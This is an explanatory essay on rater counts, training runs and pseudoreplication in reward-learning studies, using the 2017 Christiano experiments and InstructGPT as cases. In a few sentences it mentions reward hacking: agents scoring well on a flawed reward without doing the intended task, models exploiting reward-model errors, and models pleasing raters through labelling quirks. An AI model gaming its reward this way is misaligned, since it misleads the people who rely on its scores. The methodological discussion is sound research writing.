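# Sample size and rater diversity in human-feedback studies of reward learning

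## How human raters enter a reward-learning experiment

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that steers a simulated robot, plays a game or answers questions) tries things out, a reward function scores its behaviour numerically, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An engineer usually writes the reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic, where it is far from clear what the engineer should write. An agent trained on a badly chosen reward can also learn to score well without doing what anyone wanted.

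Reward learning replaces an engineer's hand-written reward formula with an estimate. People look at samples of behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A statistical model, called the reward model, uses their choices to estimate a score for any behaviour, including behaviour nobody has looked at. Two research groups independently proposed the idea in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came later, with work on language models.

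A rater is a person whose judgements train or evaluate a reward-learning system. Some experiments have one rater, who may be an author of the paper, and others have dozens. How much the number of raters matters depends on where in the procedure they take part.

### From clips to a trained agent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of the procedure and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure runs three processes in parallel.

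1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on whatever reward the reward model currently predicts.
2. The software takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, or clicks "tie" or "can't tell".
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward model, which is a neural network, so that its scores fit all the answers so far.

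A comparison is one judgement of which of two behaviours is better. An item is what the rater is asked about, here the pair of clips on the screen. If five raters judge the same pair, that gives five comparisons of one item. A training run is one complete training of an agent or model from one random starting point, or seed. A second run with the same rater and a new seed will usually produce a somewhat different agent.

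Researchers use a reward model to reduce the human time an experiment needs. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did. On the robot tasks, they made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which comes to an hour or less.

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the answers before training, using simulated answers, with poor results. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. The early clips had not covered the situations the agent later reached. Raters therefore have to be available while the agent trains, and each answer has some influence on which clips appear later.

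The wording of the question matters too. For a one-legged hopping robot, raters were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as the tie-breaker. This is closer to applying a rule than to expressing a personal preference, so two careful raters should agree most of the time, and when they disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake.

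### The Bradley–Terry model

The fitting step needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players: a difference in score predicts how often one side wins. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, which gives a number for each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ in a clip, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of those numbers over the first and the second clip. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is

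$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t).$$

Suppose the robot hops in clip 1 and falls over in clip 2, and the reward model gives the clips totals of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Totals of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards before the agent trains on them.

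Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks the hopping robot and 1.70 if the rater picks the fallen one, in which case the optimiser will push the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people hit the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability for the hopping robot from 0.82 to 0.79 and prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95.

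The formula contains one reward function and two clips, but no term for the rater. Each record in the database likewise holds the first clip, the second clip and the answer, with no field identifying the rater.

A small calculation shows what gets lost. Four raters see the pair above, and three choose clip 1. Taken alone, that item fits best at a probability of 0.75, which means a reward difference of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. One undecided rater who answers the same question four times and picks clip 1 three times produces exactly the same number. If twenty raters split evenly, ten firmly on each side, the best-fitting difference is zero, just as if all twenty had clicked "tie". (A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of items, so it ends up with a compromise over all of them rather than an exact fit to each one. That doesn't bring the rater back.)

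The standard procedure assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. A reward model that makes this assumption but learns from several people's answers is a pooled reward model, since it treats them all as one person. Some models include a term for each rater, but the standard procedure does not. In the original Atari experiments, more than one contractor could label the same run, and Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons why human answers often worked a little less well than simulated ones.

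### Responses to a prompt

In experiments with language models, raters judge pieces of text instead of clips. The agent is the language model, its behaviour is a response to a prompt, and an item is a prompt together with the candidate responses shown to the rater. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which raters picked the best of four responses, because once someone has read a long prompt, reading four responses instead of two adds little work.

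*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on the predicted reward. A ranking of four responses contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, all from one person in one sitting. The researchers found these comparisons so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them into the data as separate examples.

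The formula hardly changes. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the probability of the observed choice is

$$\hat P[y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

The reward model now scores a whole response rather than each step of a clip. The final step also carries a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because a model optimised too strongly for the predicted reward ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The formula still has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues show that the same formula underlies direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. That method therefore has no term for the rater either.

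The kind of question does change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, 87 participants saw two responses side by side and marked which one they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions did not specify whether a more personal answer was better. Unlike the hopping robot experiment, this study had no rule that determined the correct answer, so two participants could disagree without either being mistaken. The formula treats such disagreement exactly as it treats an accidental answer.

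### Supplying training judgements and judging the result

So far the raters have only supplied training data. People or an automated measure must also evaluate the finished system. If people do this, they need not be the same raters or the same number of raters.

In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) used far more people to judge their robots than to train them. They wanted a simulated robot to move politely through crowds, so they wrote down a goal for each of four scenes and chose the better of each pair of robot paths themselves. One of the methods they used fitted a reward function to these choices, while their own method, SortCMA, used the choices to search directly for good settings. They recruited 150 people online to judge the resulting videos and analysed the answers of 113. When these people ranked the robots, they put the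 SortCMA robot above an untuned default 81% of the time in one scene and below it 81% of the time in another. The ranking videos didn't mark collisions, which may have made some robots look better than they were. A sample of 113 gives a reasonably precise estimate of how people see those videos, but it can't show how the robots would have moved if someone else had chosen between the paths.

Studies tend to have fewer training raters than final judges because a training rater must be available throughout training, since each question depends on the previous answer. An author is the easiest person to find for this. Final judges can all work at the same time, and their task is short. The median participant in the study by Keselman and colleagues needed 15 minutes.

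An experiment can also use human raters only for evaluation. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a program that reads the text in generated images supplied the training preferences, and one author did the human evaluation by judging the results for 30 prompts.

Reports are often vaguer about the people who supply training data than about those who judge the results. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model for off-road robot navigation to 350 human answers but did not state how many people gave them. Three annotators then compared the finished robots without knowing which was which. In one setting, asking raters for the reasons behind their choices raised a robot's preference rate from 33.1 ± 6.4% to 65.4 ± 7.2%. The ± is the spread across the three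 annotators and does not measure how much the results would change if different people had supplied the 350 answers.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because success shows that the model has learned to please them, possibly by exploiting quirks in how they label. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their training contractors as judges, but added a group of held-out raters who had supplied none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training group did. That is decent evidence that the model doesn't please only the raters who trained it, although both groups came through the same vendors.

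### Tasks with and without a known score

Some tasks can be judged without a person. Atari games have a built-in score, and the standard simulated-robot tasks come with an existing reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid the score or reward function from the agent, had people supply comparisons, and then used it to measure how well the agent had learned.

A known score can also supply the feedback for training. Whenever the software needs a comparison, it looks up which clip earned more true reward and returns that clip as the answer. A program that gives judgements in place of a person is called a simulated rater. It costs almost nothing and is not affected by fatigue, so researchers can repeat a training run as often as their computers allow.

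Researchers can also simulate raters for text if they first build a way to score it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to measure how positive a text was, and used it in place of a human rater. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated answers, the language model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable measure, because a checker can often test whether an answer is correct. Developers can then train on the checker's results without a reward model or raters.

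People do not always prefer the behavior that scores higher, even on a task built around that score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labelled pairs of robot clips, with each clip's true score displayed above it to help with close calls. The paper shows one kind of pair where most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip, because the higher-scoring robot looked clumsy or took a roundabout path. A simulated rater would always have chosen the higher-scoring clip. Some studies therefore add human raters on some of their tasks. *PAWS* (2026) used simulated answers for its robot tasks and, on two of them, also collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten labelers who were not authors.

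Reward learning is meant for tasks that have no score to look up. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They had no reward function for backflips, so they gave the comparisons themselves, and the evidence that it worked is a video. Most of what people want from a chatbot (helpfulness, tone, a good summary) also has no score to look up. Ziegler and colleagues note that such questions have no unambiguous right answer, especially when two responses are similar. The only way to check one person's judgement is then to ask another person, or to ask the same person again.

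## Comparisons, raters and training runs as sample sizes

Asking the same rater again gives a more certain estimate of that person's preference, while asking another rater adds information about people in general. An experiment that collects thousands of answers from one rater therefore has a sample size of one for any question about people in general.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates this with height. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten independent pieces of information about the average height of a population, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. The repeated measurements help estimate that person's height very well but don't help much with anyone else's.

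The sample size of a reward-learning experiment could be counted in at least three ways: by comparisons, raters or training runs. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest thing that yields a measurement. If the treatment is a training method, the experimental unit is a whole training run. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for a robot task all belong to one run, so they are observations rather than experimental units.

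### Participant effects and run noise

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one. A participant supplies the feedback for one training run with each method, and the researcher subtracts the old method's score from the new method's score. The difference is the gain, and the pair of training runs behind it counts as one run in what follows. The researcher can repeat the exercise with the same participant and a new seed, or with a new participant. Write $D_{jk}$ for the gain of participant $j$ in run $k$:

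$$D_{jk}=\mu+P_j+E_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain over everyone who might have taken part. Participant $j$'s own long-run average differs from $\mu$ by $P_j$, the participant effect. Whatever changes from one run to the next with the same person goes into $E_{jk}$, the run noise. Let $T$ be the variance of the participant effects and $S$ the variance of the run noise. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, and a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.)

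If $J$ participants complete $K$ runs each, the average of all the gains is

$$\bar D=\mu+\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}P_j+\frac{1}{JK}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}E_{jk}.$$

Averaging $n$ independent quantities divides their variance by $n$. The average contains $J$ separate participant effects and $JK$ separate pieces of run noise, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{T}{J}+\frac{S}{JK}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and $\mu$. Extra participants reduce both terms, while extra runs reduce only the second. *How Many Participants?* (Miller, 2023) gives the same formula for reaction-time experiments, with $S$ equal to twice the variance of a single measurement because a difference between two conditions contains the noise of both. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) gives the intermediate step, in which each participant's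 average has a variance of $T+S/K$ and averaging over $J$ participants divides that variance by $J$.

In an invented example, the true population gain is 10 points, the participant effects have a standard deviation of 15, and the run noise has a standard deviation of 10, so $T=225$ and $S=100$. If one participant completes five runs, the variance of the estimated gain is $225/1+100/5=245$ and the standard error is 15.7. A researcher who uses only the spread of those runs will calculate a standard error of $10/\sqrt5$, or 4.5. If the same number of runs is split among five participants, the variance is $225/5+100/5=65$ and the standard error is 8.1.

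| Participants | Runs each | Total runs | Standard error for the population gain (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 3.6 |

The figure of 4.5 correctly measures how far the average of five runs is likely to fall from this participant's own long-run gain, but it greatly understates the uncertainty about the population gain. If participant effects and run noise are both normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval based on the five runs will miss the population gain about 47% of the time.

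No analysis of those five runs can fix this. They all share the same $P_1$, which shifts their average without affecting their spread, so the data contain no information about $T$. If $T$ is zero, 4.5 is right, but the researcher has to get that assumption from somewhere else. With five participants and one run each, the spread of the results reflects both participant effects and run noise, so the ordinary standard error is about right.

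### More participants or more runs

For a fixed total number of runs, $S/(JK)$ stays the same however the researcher divides them among participants, while $T/J$ falls with each added participant. In theory, then, using more participants is never worse, and how much it helps depends on the size of $T$ relative to $S$.

In experimental psychology, Miller checked this on real data by drawing virtual experiments from eight large reaction-time datasets, holding total trials constant. For 14 of 19 effects, many participants with few trials each gave the better chance of detecting the effect. For four, the split made little difference. The one exception was an effect that barely existed until a participant had done about 100 trials, which the formula doesn't allow for. Reward learning has a similar constraint, since a participant who stops before the agent has learned anything contributes no usable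 gain.

Repeated measurements can still help when individual measurements vary more within a participant than the participants' true values vary between people, as they did in all eight experimental paradigms that Baker and colleagues examined. In an attention experiment with standard deviations of 151 milliseconds within a participant and 41 between participants, eight people with more than 50 trials each gave about the same chance of detecting the effect as somewhat more than 20 people with fewer than ten trials each. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* examines the opposite case, an illusion in which a speaker's lip movements change the syllable a listener hears, and which some people experience much more often than others. In simulations, raising the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 did not increase the chance of detecting a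 difference between groups.

Whether reward learning resembles the attention experiment or the illusion probably depends on what the raters judge. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories, choosing between one from a model trained to reason before answering and one from a model without that training. They preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time overall, but individual rates ranged from 36.7% to 80%. The usual 95% intervals for a proportion are about 24% to 49% for the lowest annotator and about 70% to 90% for the highest. Two studies that each used only one of these annotators would have reached opposite conclusions with fair confidence.

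The highest and lowest rates were 43 percentage points apart. If all seven had the same underlying rate and answered independently, the gap would typically be about 17 points, so chance alone would rarely produce one this large. This makes $T=0$ an unattractive default for questions of taste, though the gap doesn't directly give $T$ for a training method because it comes from judgements of finished text.

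Variation between training runs also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses measured run-to-run variation to calculate that each method needs about 99 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points, and about 16 for a gain of five. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points that researchers would usually quote for a test of 1,000 questions.

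A few runs can also give a misleading estimate of $S$. On two simulated-robot tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the confidence interval was narrower after three seeds than after 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Results from three participants can be similar by chance too.

It may be possible to remove part of $S$ without further training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates real differences between training seeds from evaluation noise, which appears when the same trained agent attempts the same map twice. Testing each agent more times averages out the evaluation noise but does not reduce differences between seeds or between participants.

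### The design effect

Individual comparisons need similar treatment. A researcher might estimate how often people in a population prefer one chatbot to another by collecting many comparisons from each rater. Survey statisticians have long dealt with data of this form, because it is cheaper to interview thirty households in one village than one household in each of thirty villages. They call each village a cluster, and here each rater's comparisons form a cluster.

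The design effect, as *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines it, is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by the variance it would have had under simple random sampling. For clusters of equal size, *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the formula

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons per rater and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between raters rather than within them. If $\rho=0$, it makes no difference who answers. If $\rho=1$, all of a rater's answers carry the same information and one would have been enough. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

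This is the earlier variance formula in another form. Let $T$ and $S$ now describe single comparisons, so that $\rho=T/(T+S)$. Then

$$\frac{T}{J}+\frac{S}{Jm}=\frac{T+S}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction on the right is the variance for $Jm$ independent comparisons, and the bracket is the design effect.

Suppose $\rho=0.05$. Then 700 comparisons from one rater have a design effect of $1+699\times0.05=35.95$, so they count as about 19 independent comparisons for estimating a population average. If the 700 comparisons are split evenly among 70 raters, the design effect is 1.45 and they count as about 483.

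| $\rho$ (illustrative) | 1 rater × 700 | 7 raters × 100 | 70 raters × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88 | 352 | 642 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 118 | 483 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 64 | 368 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 34 | 250 |

With one rater, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 20 when $\rho=0.05$, however many the researcher collects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this ceiling for language models that judge the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten judgements of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again.

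Nobody seems to have a good value of $\rho$ for human feedback. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.20, with a very wide range. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the design effect to groups of raters who work under shared conditions, and notes that nobody has measured the correlation directly. For the story experiment, a rough guess is 0.10. Its statistical models gave a median variance of 0.38 between annotators and 0.28 between story pairs, and models of this type fix the remaining noise at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. For the hopping robot, where raters had a written rule to follow, $\rho$ should be much closer to zero.

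The low effective sample sizes apply only when estimating a population average. If the aim is to learn what this one rater prefers, all 700 comparisons count, because they don't have to represent anyone else. A personal assistant that adapts to its owner, for example, needs many answers from its owner and none from other people. The timing of the answers may still matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stress during the work could shift a rater's choices. If so, 700 answers from one stressful week would be a poor guide to that person's preferences in general.

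The design effect is exact for simple averages but only a guide for a reward model, which estimates many quantities at once from questions that depend on earlier answers. The usual fitting procedure doesn't adjust for the design effect. The objective Liu and colleagues set out averages over $n$ comparisons, so an uncertainty estimate that treats those $n$ as independent will be too small if raters differ. Spreading the comparisons over 70 people gives a decent sample of opinion, but it doesn't replace repeated training. If all 700 comparisons go into one pooled reward model and one agent, the researcher has only one training run.

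### Pseudoreplication

Biologists call the underlying mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, a researcher takes ten measurements from each of two rats to estimate a population average whose true value is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and excludes the true value. Using only each rat's average gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which is too wide to be useful because two rats provide little information about a population.

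Pseudoreplication produces false discoveries. Lazic reports that with two groups of ten observations and an intraclass correlation of 0.30 within groups, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will do so 37% of the time. The mistake is also common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%. The rest didn't give enough information to tell.

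Evaluations of AI systems are open to the same error when each rater judges many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used a dataset in which 123 raters had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse, and resampled the ratings either by keeping each rater's answers together across conversations or by drawing raters afresh for every conversation. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept the answers together and 0.019 when they didn't. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference exists. On a dataset of social media comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the smallest number of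 ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Whether an analysis commits pseudoreplication depends on its conclusion as well as its data. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, points out that repeated measurements on one mouse are valid replicates for a claim about that mouse but pseudoreplicates for a claim about mice in general. Similarly, if a reward-learning paper uses one of its authors as the only rater and reports error bars over five seeds, readers can use the error bars to predict a sixth run with that author, but using them to predict results with other people is pseudoreplication.

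When a study has several participants, the researcher can average each participant's runs and analyse the averages, or fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the variation between participants and the effect of the method.

### Comparing two methods with the same participants

The gain $D_{jk}$ assumes that each participant works with both methods, which makes the study a within-subjects design. A between-subjects design, in which one group works with the old method and a different group with the new one, usually needs far more people.

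Some participants will produce better agents than others with either method, because they answer more consistently or understand the task better. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that participants' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 30 with either method, and that each training run adds noise with a variance of 50, so the two runs used to calculate each gain add a total of $S=100$. If two separate groups of $J$ people each use one method, the variance of the difference between the group averages is $2\times(900+50)/J$, or $1900/J$. If $J$ people each use both methods once, the variance is $(225+100)/J$, or $325/J$. A standard error of 5 points therefore requires 76 people per group, or 152 in all, with separate groups, and 13 people if everyone uses both methods.

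The saving comes from subtracting one of each participant's scores from the other. A participant who produces good agents raises both scores, so most of that advantage disappears from the difference. In the example, long-run scores with the two methods have a correlation of 0.875 across participants. If the correlation were zero, the subtraction would remove nothing. Jordan shows the same dependence in simulated experiments that give each mouse a different treatment in each eye. Pairing the eyes makes little difference to the analysis if the mice are much alike, but if they vary about as much as the treatment effect does, an analysis that ignores the pairing is far less likely to detect the effect.

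Subtraction cannot remove differences between annotators in the gain itself. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for sentences. Annotators' overall generosity accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, while the model that chose the emojis accounted for 0.7%. Every annotator rated every model, so generosity cancels when the models are compared. But the annotators also favoured different models. Removing either of two annotators changed the winner, and one model moved between first and last place depending on whose ratings were left out. The term $T$ measures this kind of variation, and a within-subjects study with one participant has no protection against it.

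Researchers can pair random seeds as well as people. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends running both methods on the same seeds in simulations, which lowers the variance of the difference between their results as long as the paired outcomes are positively correlated. The benefit is less certain with human feedback. The same seed can reproduce the agent's starting point, but the participant may answer differently the second time, and the two runs will then diverge.

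When the same people use both methods, they are already practised or tired by the time they reach the second. Practice can have a large effect. In one of Miller's datasets, the difference in response times between words and non-words fell by about half after 100 trials. The standard precaution is to have half the participants start with each method, so that practice doesn't favour either one. With a single participant, one method has to come first, and alternating the order in later runs only partly corrects for this.

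## What a single-participant experiment can and cannot show

Several well-known demonstrations of reward learning used only one training run, and some of those relied on one person's answers. Whether that is a weakness depends on what the researchers claim. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues are a good test case because authors supplied the feedback for some tasks and contractors for the rest, and the evidence is strong for some claims but limited for others.

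### The human-feedback runs of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They trained agents on human comparisons, simulated comparisons, and each task's known reward. Their graphs show averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games, but the human-feedback results come from a single run per task.

An author gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, a reaching arm called Reacher and a running robot called Cheetah, because time was short. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm gave it for the other six. Progress on Hopper, the one-legged robot, was irregular, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule. The procedure requires a quarter of the comparisons at the start and the rest at a gradually falling rate. If the answers arrive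 late, the agent keeps training with an outdated reward model. A second run with a contractor who kept to the schedule would have shown how much the delay hurt training.

The contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. They signed up for time slots in a shared spreadsheet, and several could share a run, so an Atari curve represents one run but not necessarily one person. If the agent learned to play, the reward model trained on their pooled comparisons was good enough for that. That doesn't mean each contractor could have trained the agent alone, since a careful contractor's comparisons can make up for a careless one's.

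Besides the backflips, Christiano and colleagues taught their agents two other behaviours for which no reward function existed, again using only their own feedback. After 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and after about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars.

### Existence claims

The backflip supports an existence claim, that the method worked at least once, with at least one person. One run is enough to support this because a one-legged robot does not do a series of backflips and land upright each time by accident, and there was no hand-written reward that could have taught it instead. The claim would still be true if nine failed runs had come before the successful one, although anyone planning to use the method would want to know about those failures.

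The claim was also worth establishing. According to Christiano and colleagues, the closest earlier work had dealt with small discrete problems and with continuous ones that had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), whereas their robots had dozens. People could reasonably doubt that anyone would have the patience to train such a robot by comparing clips, and one author removed that doubt by training one with an hour of comparisons.

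The driving result is a little weaker. The agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. A half-trained agent might also spend some time next to other cars. Unlike the backflip, the driving result would need a control run, in which the agent learned from random answers, to show how much of the behaviour came from the feedback.

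### Claims that one method beats another

A comparison between methods depends on how much results vary from run to run, and a single run contains no information about that. The other runs can help if one is willing to assume that human-feedback runs vary about as much as simulated ones. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $n$ simulated-feedback runs. At 95% confidence, the single human run differs from them only if its distance from their average exceeds

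$$t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}},$$

where $t$ is a multiplier that allows for having estimated $s$ from so few runs. For the robots, $n=5$ and $t=2.78$, so the human run would have to be about 3.0 standard deviations away. For the Atari games, $n=3$ and $t=4.30$, and the distance rises to about 5.0.

Few differences are that large. On most tasks human feedback did as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and no single curve could establish a difference that small. The pattern across fifteen tasks is better evidence than any one of them, because chance would have to skew the results in the same direction repeatedly, but it is still evidence about one small pool of raters.

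On the Ant task, human feedback did clearly better than simulated feedback. But the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, while the simulated feedback came from the task's reward function, which gave only a cruder bonus for this. A program that followed the contractors' instructions might have done just as well, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of the instructions than about human raters.

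Money probably didn't prevent a second human run. Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run costs about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. At those prices, repeating the human run on all seven games would have cost a little over $400. Finding people who will answer at the right moments for a day is harder, and the paper mentions the shortage of time and the contractors' uneven pace.

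### From one success to most people

A population claim is a claim about how a method performs across a defined group of people, for example that most adults could use it to train a robot. Suppose that a share $p$ of the group would succeed. If researchers draw $n$ members at random, the probability that all of them succeed is $p^n$. When that probability is below 0.05, a perfect record would be a surprise, so observing one rules out that value of $p$ at 95% confidence. The smallest share that remains possible is

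$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Participants, all successful | Success share is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success is thus compatible with a method that fails for 19 people out of 20. Four successes out of four raise the lower bound only to 47%, so even if every participant succeeds, a study needs at least five to support the claim that the method works for most people. The bound also doesn't measure how well the method works for those who succeed.

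For this calculation, researchers must define success in advance. $n$ is the number of participants, so twenty successful runs with the same participant still give $n = 1$. If each participant completes only one run, $p$ is the probability that a run with a randomly chosen person succeeds, and a failure counts against the method whether it results from an unlucky seed or an unsuitable person.

Neurophysiologists have a similar problem because many of their studies customarily use two animals. In *What to do if N is two?*, Fries and Maris (2021) describe a widespread belief that the second animal permits an inference about the population. They argue that any useful inference is still limited to the animals studied, whether there are one, two or a few. The table partly shows why, since a second success raises the bound only from 5% to 22%.

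Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* discusses psychology's dependence on available undergraduates, and quotes a warning that even tiny departures from random sampling can have arbitrarily large effects on a statistical analysis. That is a worst case, but recruiting a co-author is more than a tiny departure. An author's success supports the 5% in the first row only if the population consists of people like the authors.

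The contractors in the 2017 study are more like a sample, but there is no good value of $n$ to put into the formula, because Christiano and colleagues thank four contractors by name along with unnamed others and do not report who worked on which run. The agent also never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

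### Non-experts and author-raters

Christiano and colleagues also say that non-experts can provide the feedback. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave comparisons for thirteen of the fifteen benchmark tasks, and the agent learned on most of those tasks. This directly supports the claim, at least for some non-experts.

The contractors had a fairly narrow job, however. Written instructions told them what to look for in each task. In Breakout, hitting the ball and breaking blocks was good, and letting the ball fall off the screen was bad. They also played each game for five minutes before labelling it. Someone else had chosen the goal, worked out how to recognise progress in a two-second clip and set up the training. For the backflip and the other new behaviours, somebody had to do all of this without a known reward to fall back on, and the authors were the raters. (The contractors'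 instructions include a rule for the "even mode" of Enduro, but the paper attributes the feedback for that behaviour to the authors.) The experiments therefore don't show a non-expert training a behaviour they had thought of themselves, which is what an ordinary user would want to do.

An author-rater, a rater who is also an author of the study, differs from an ordinary user in at least three ways.

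An author's most obvious advantage as a rater is knowing the algorithm. An author knows that the reward model adds up rewards over a whole clip, and that the software discards "can't tell" responses but trains on ties. Early in training, when neither clip contains anything like a backflip, an author who understands why rewarding partial progress helps can deliberately choose the clip in which the robot leans in a useful direction. Contractors sometimes gave this kind of help without being told to. On Enduro they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score, which rarely got past a car by random exploration.

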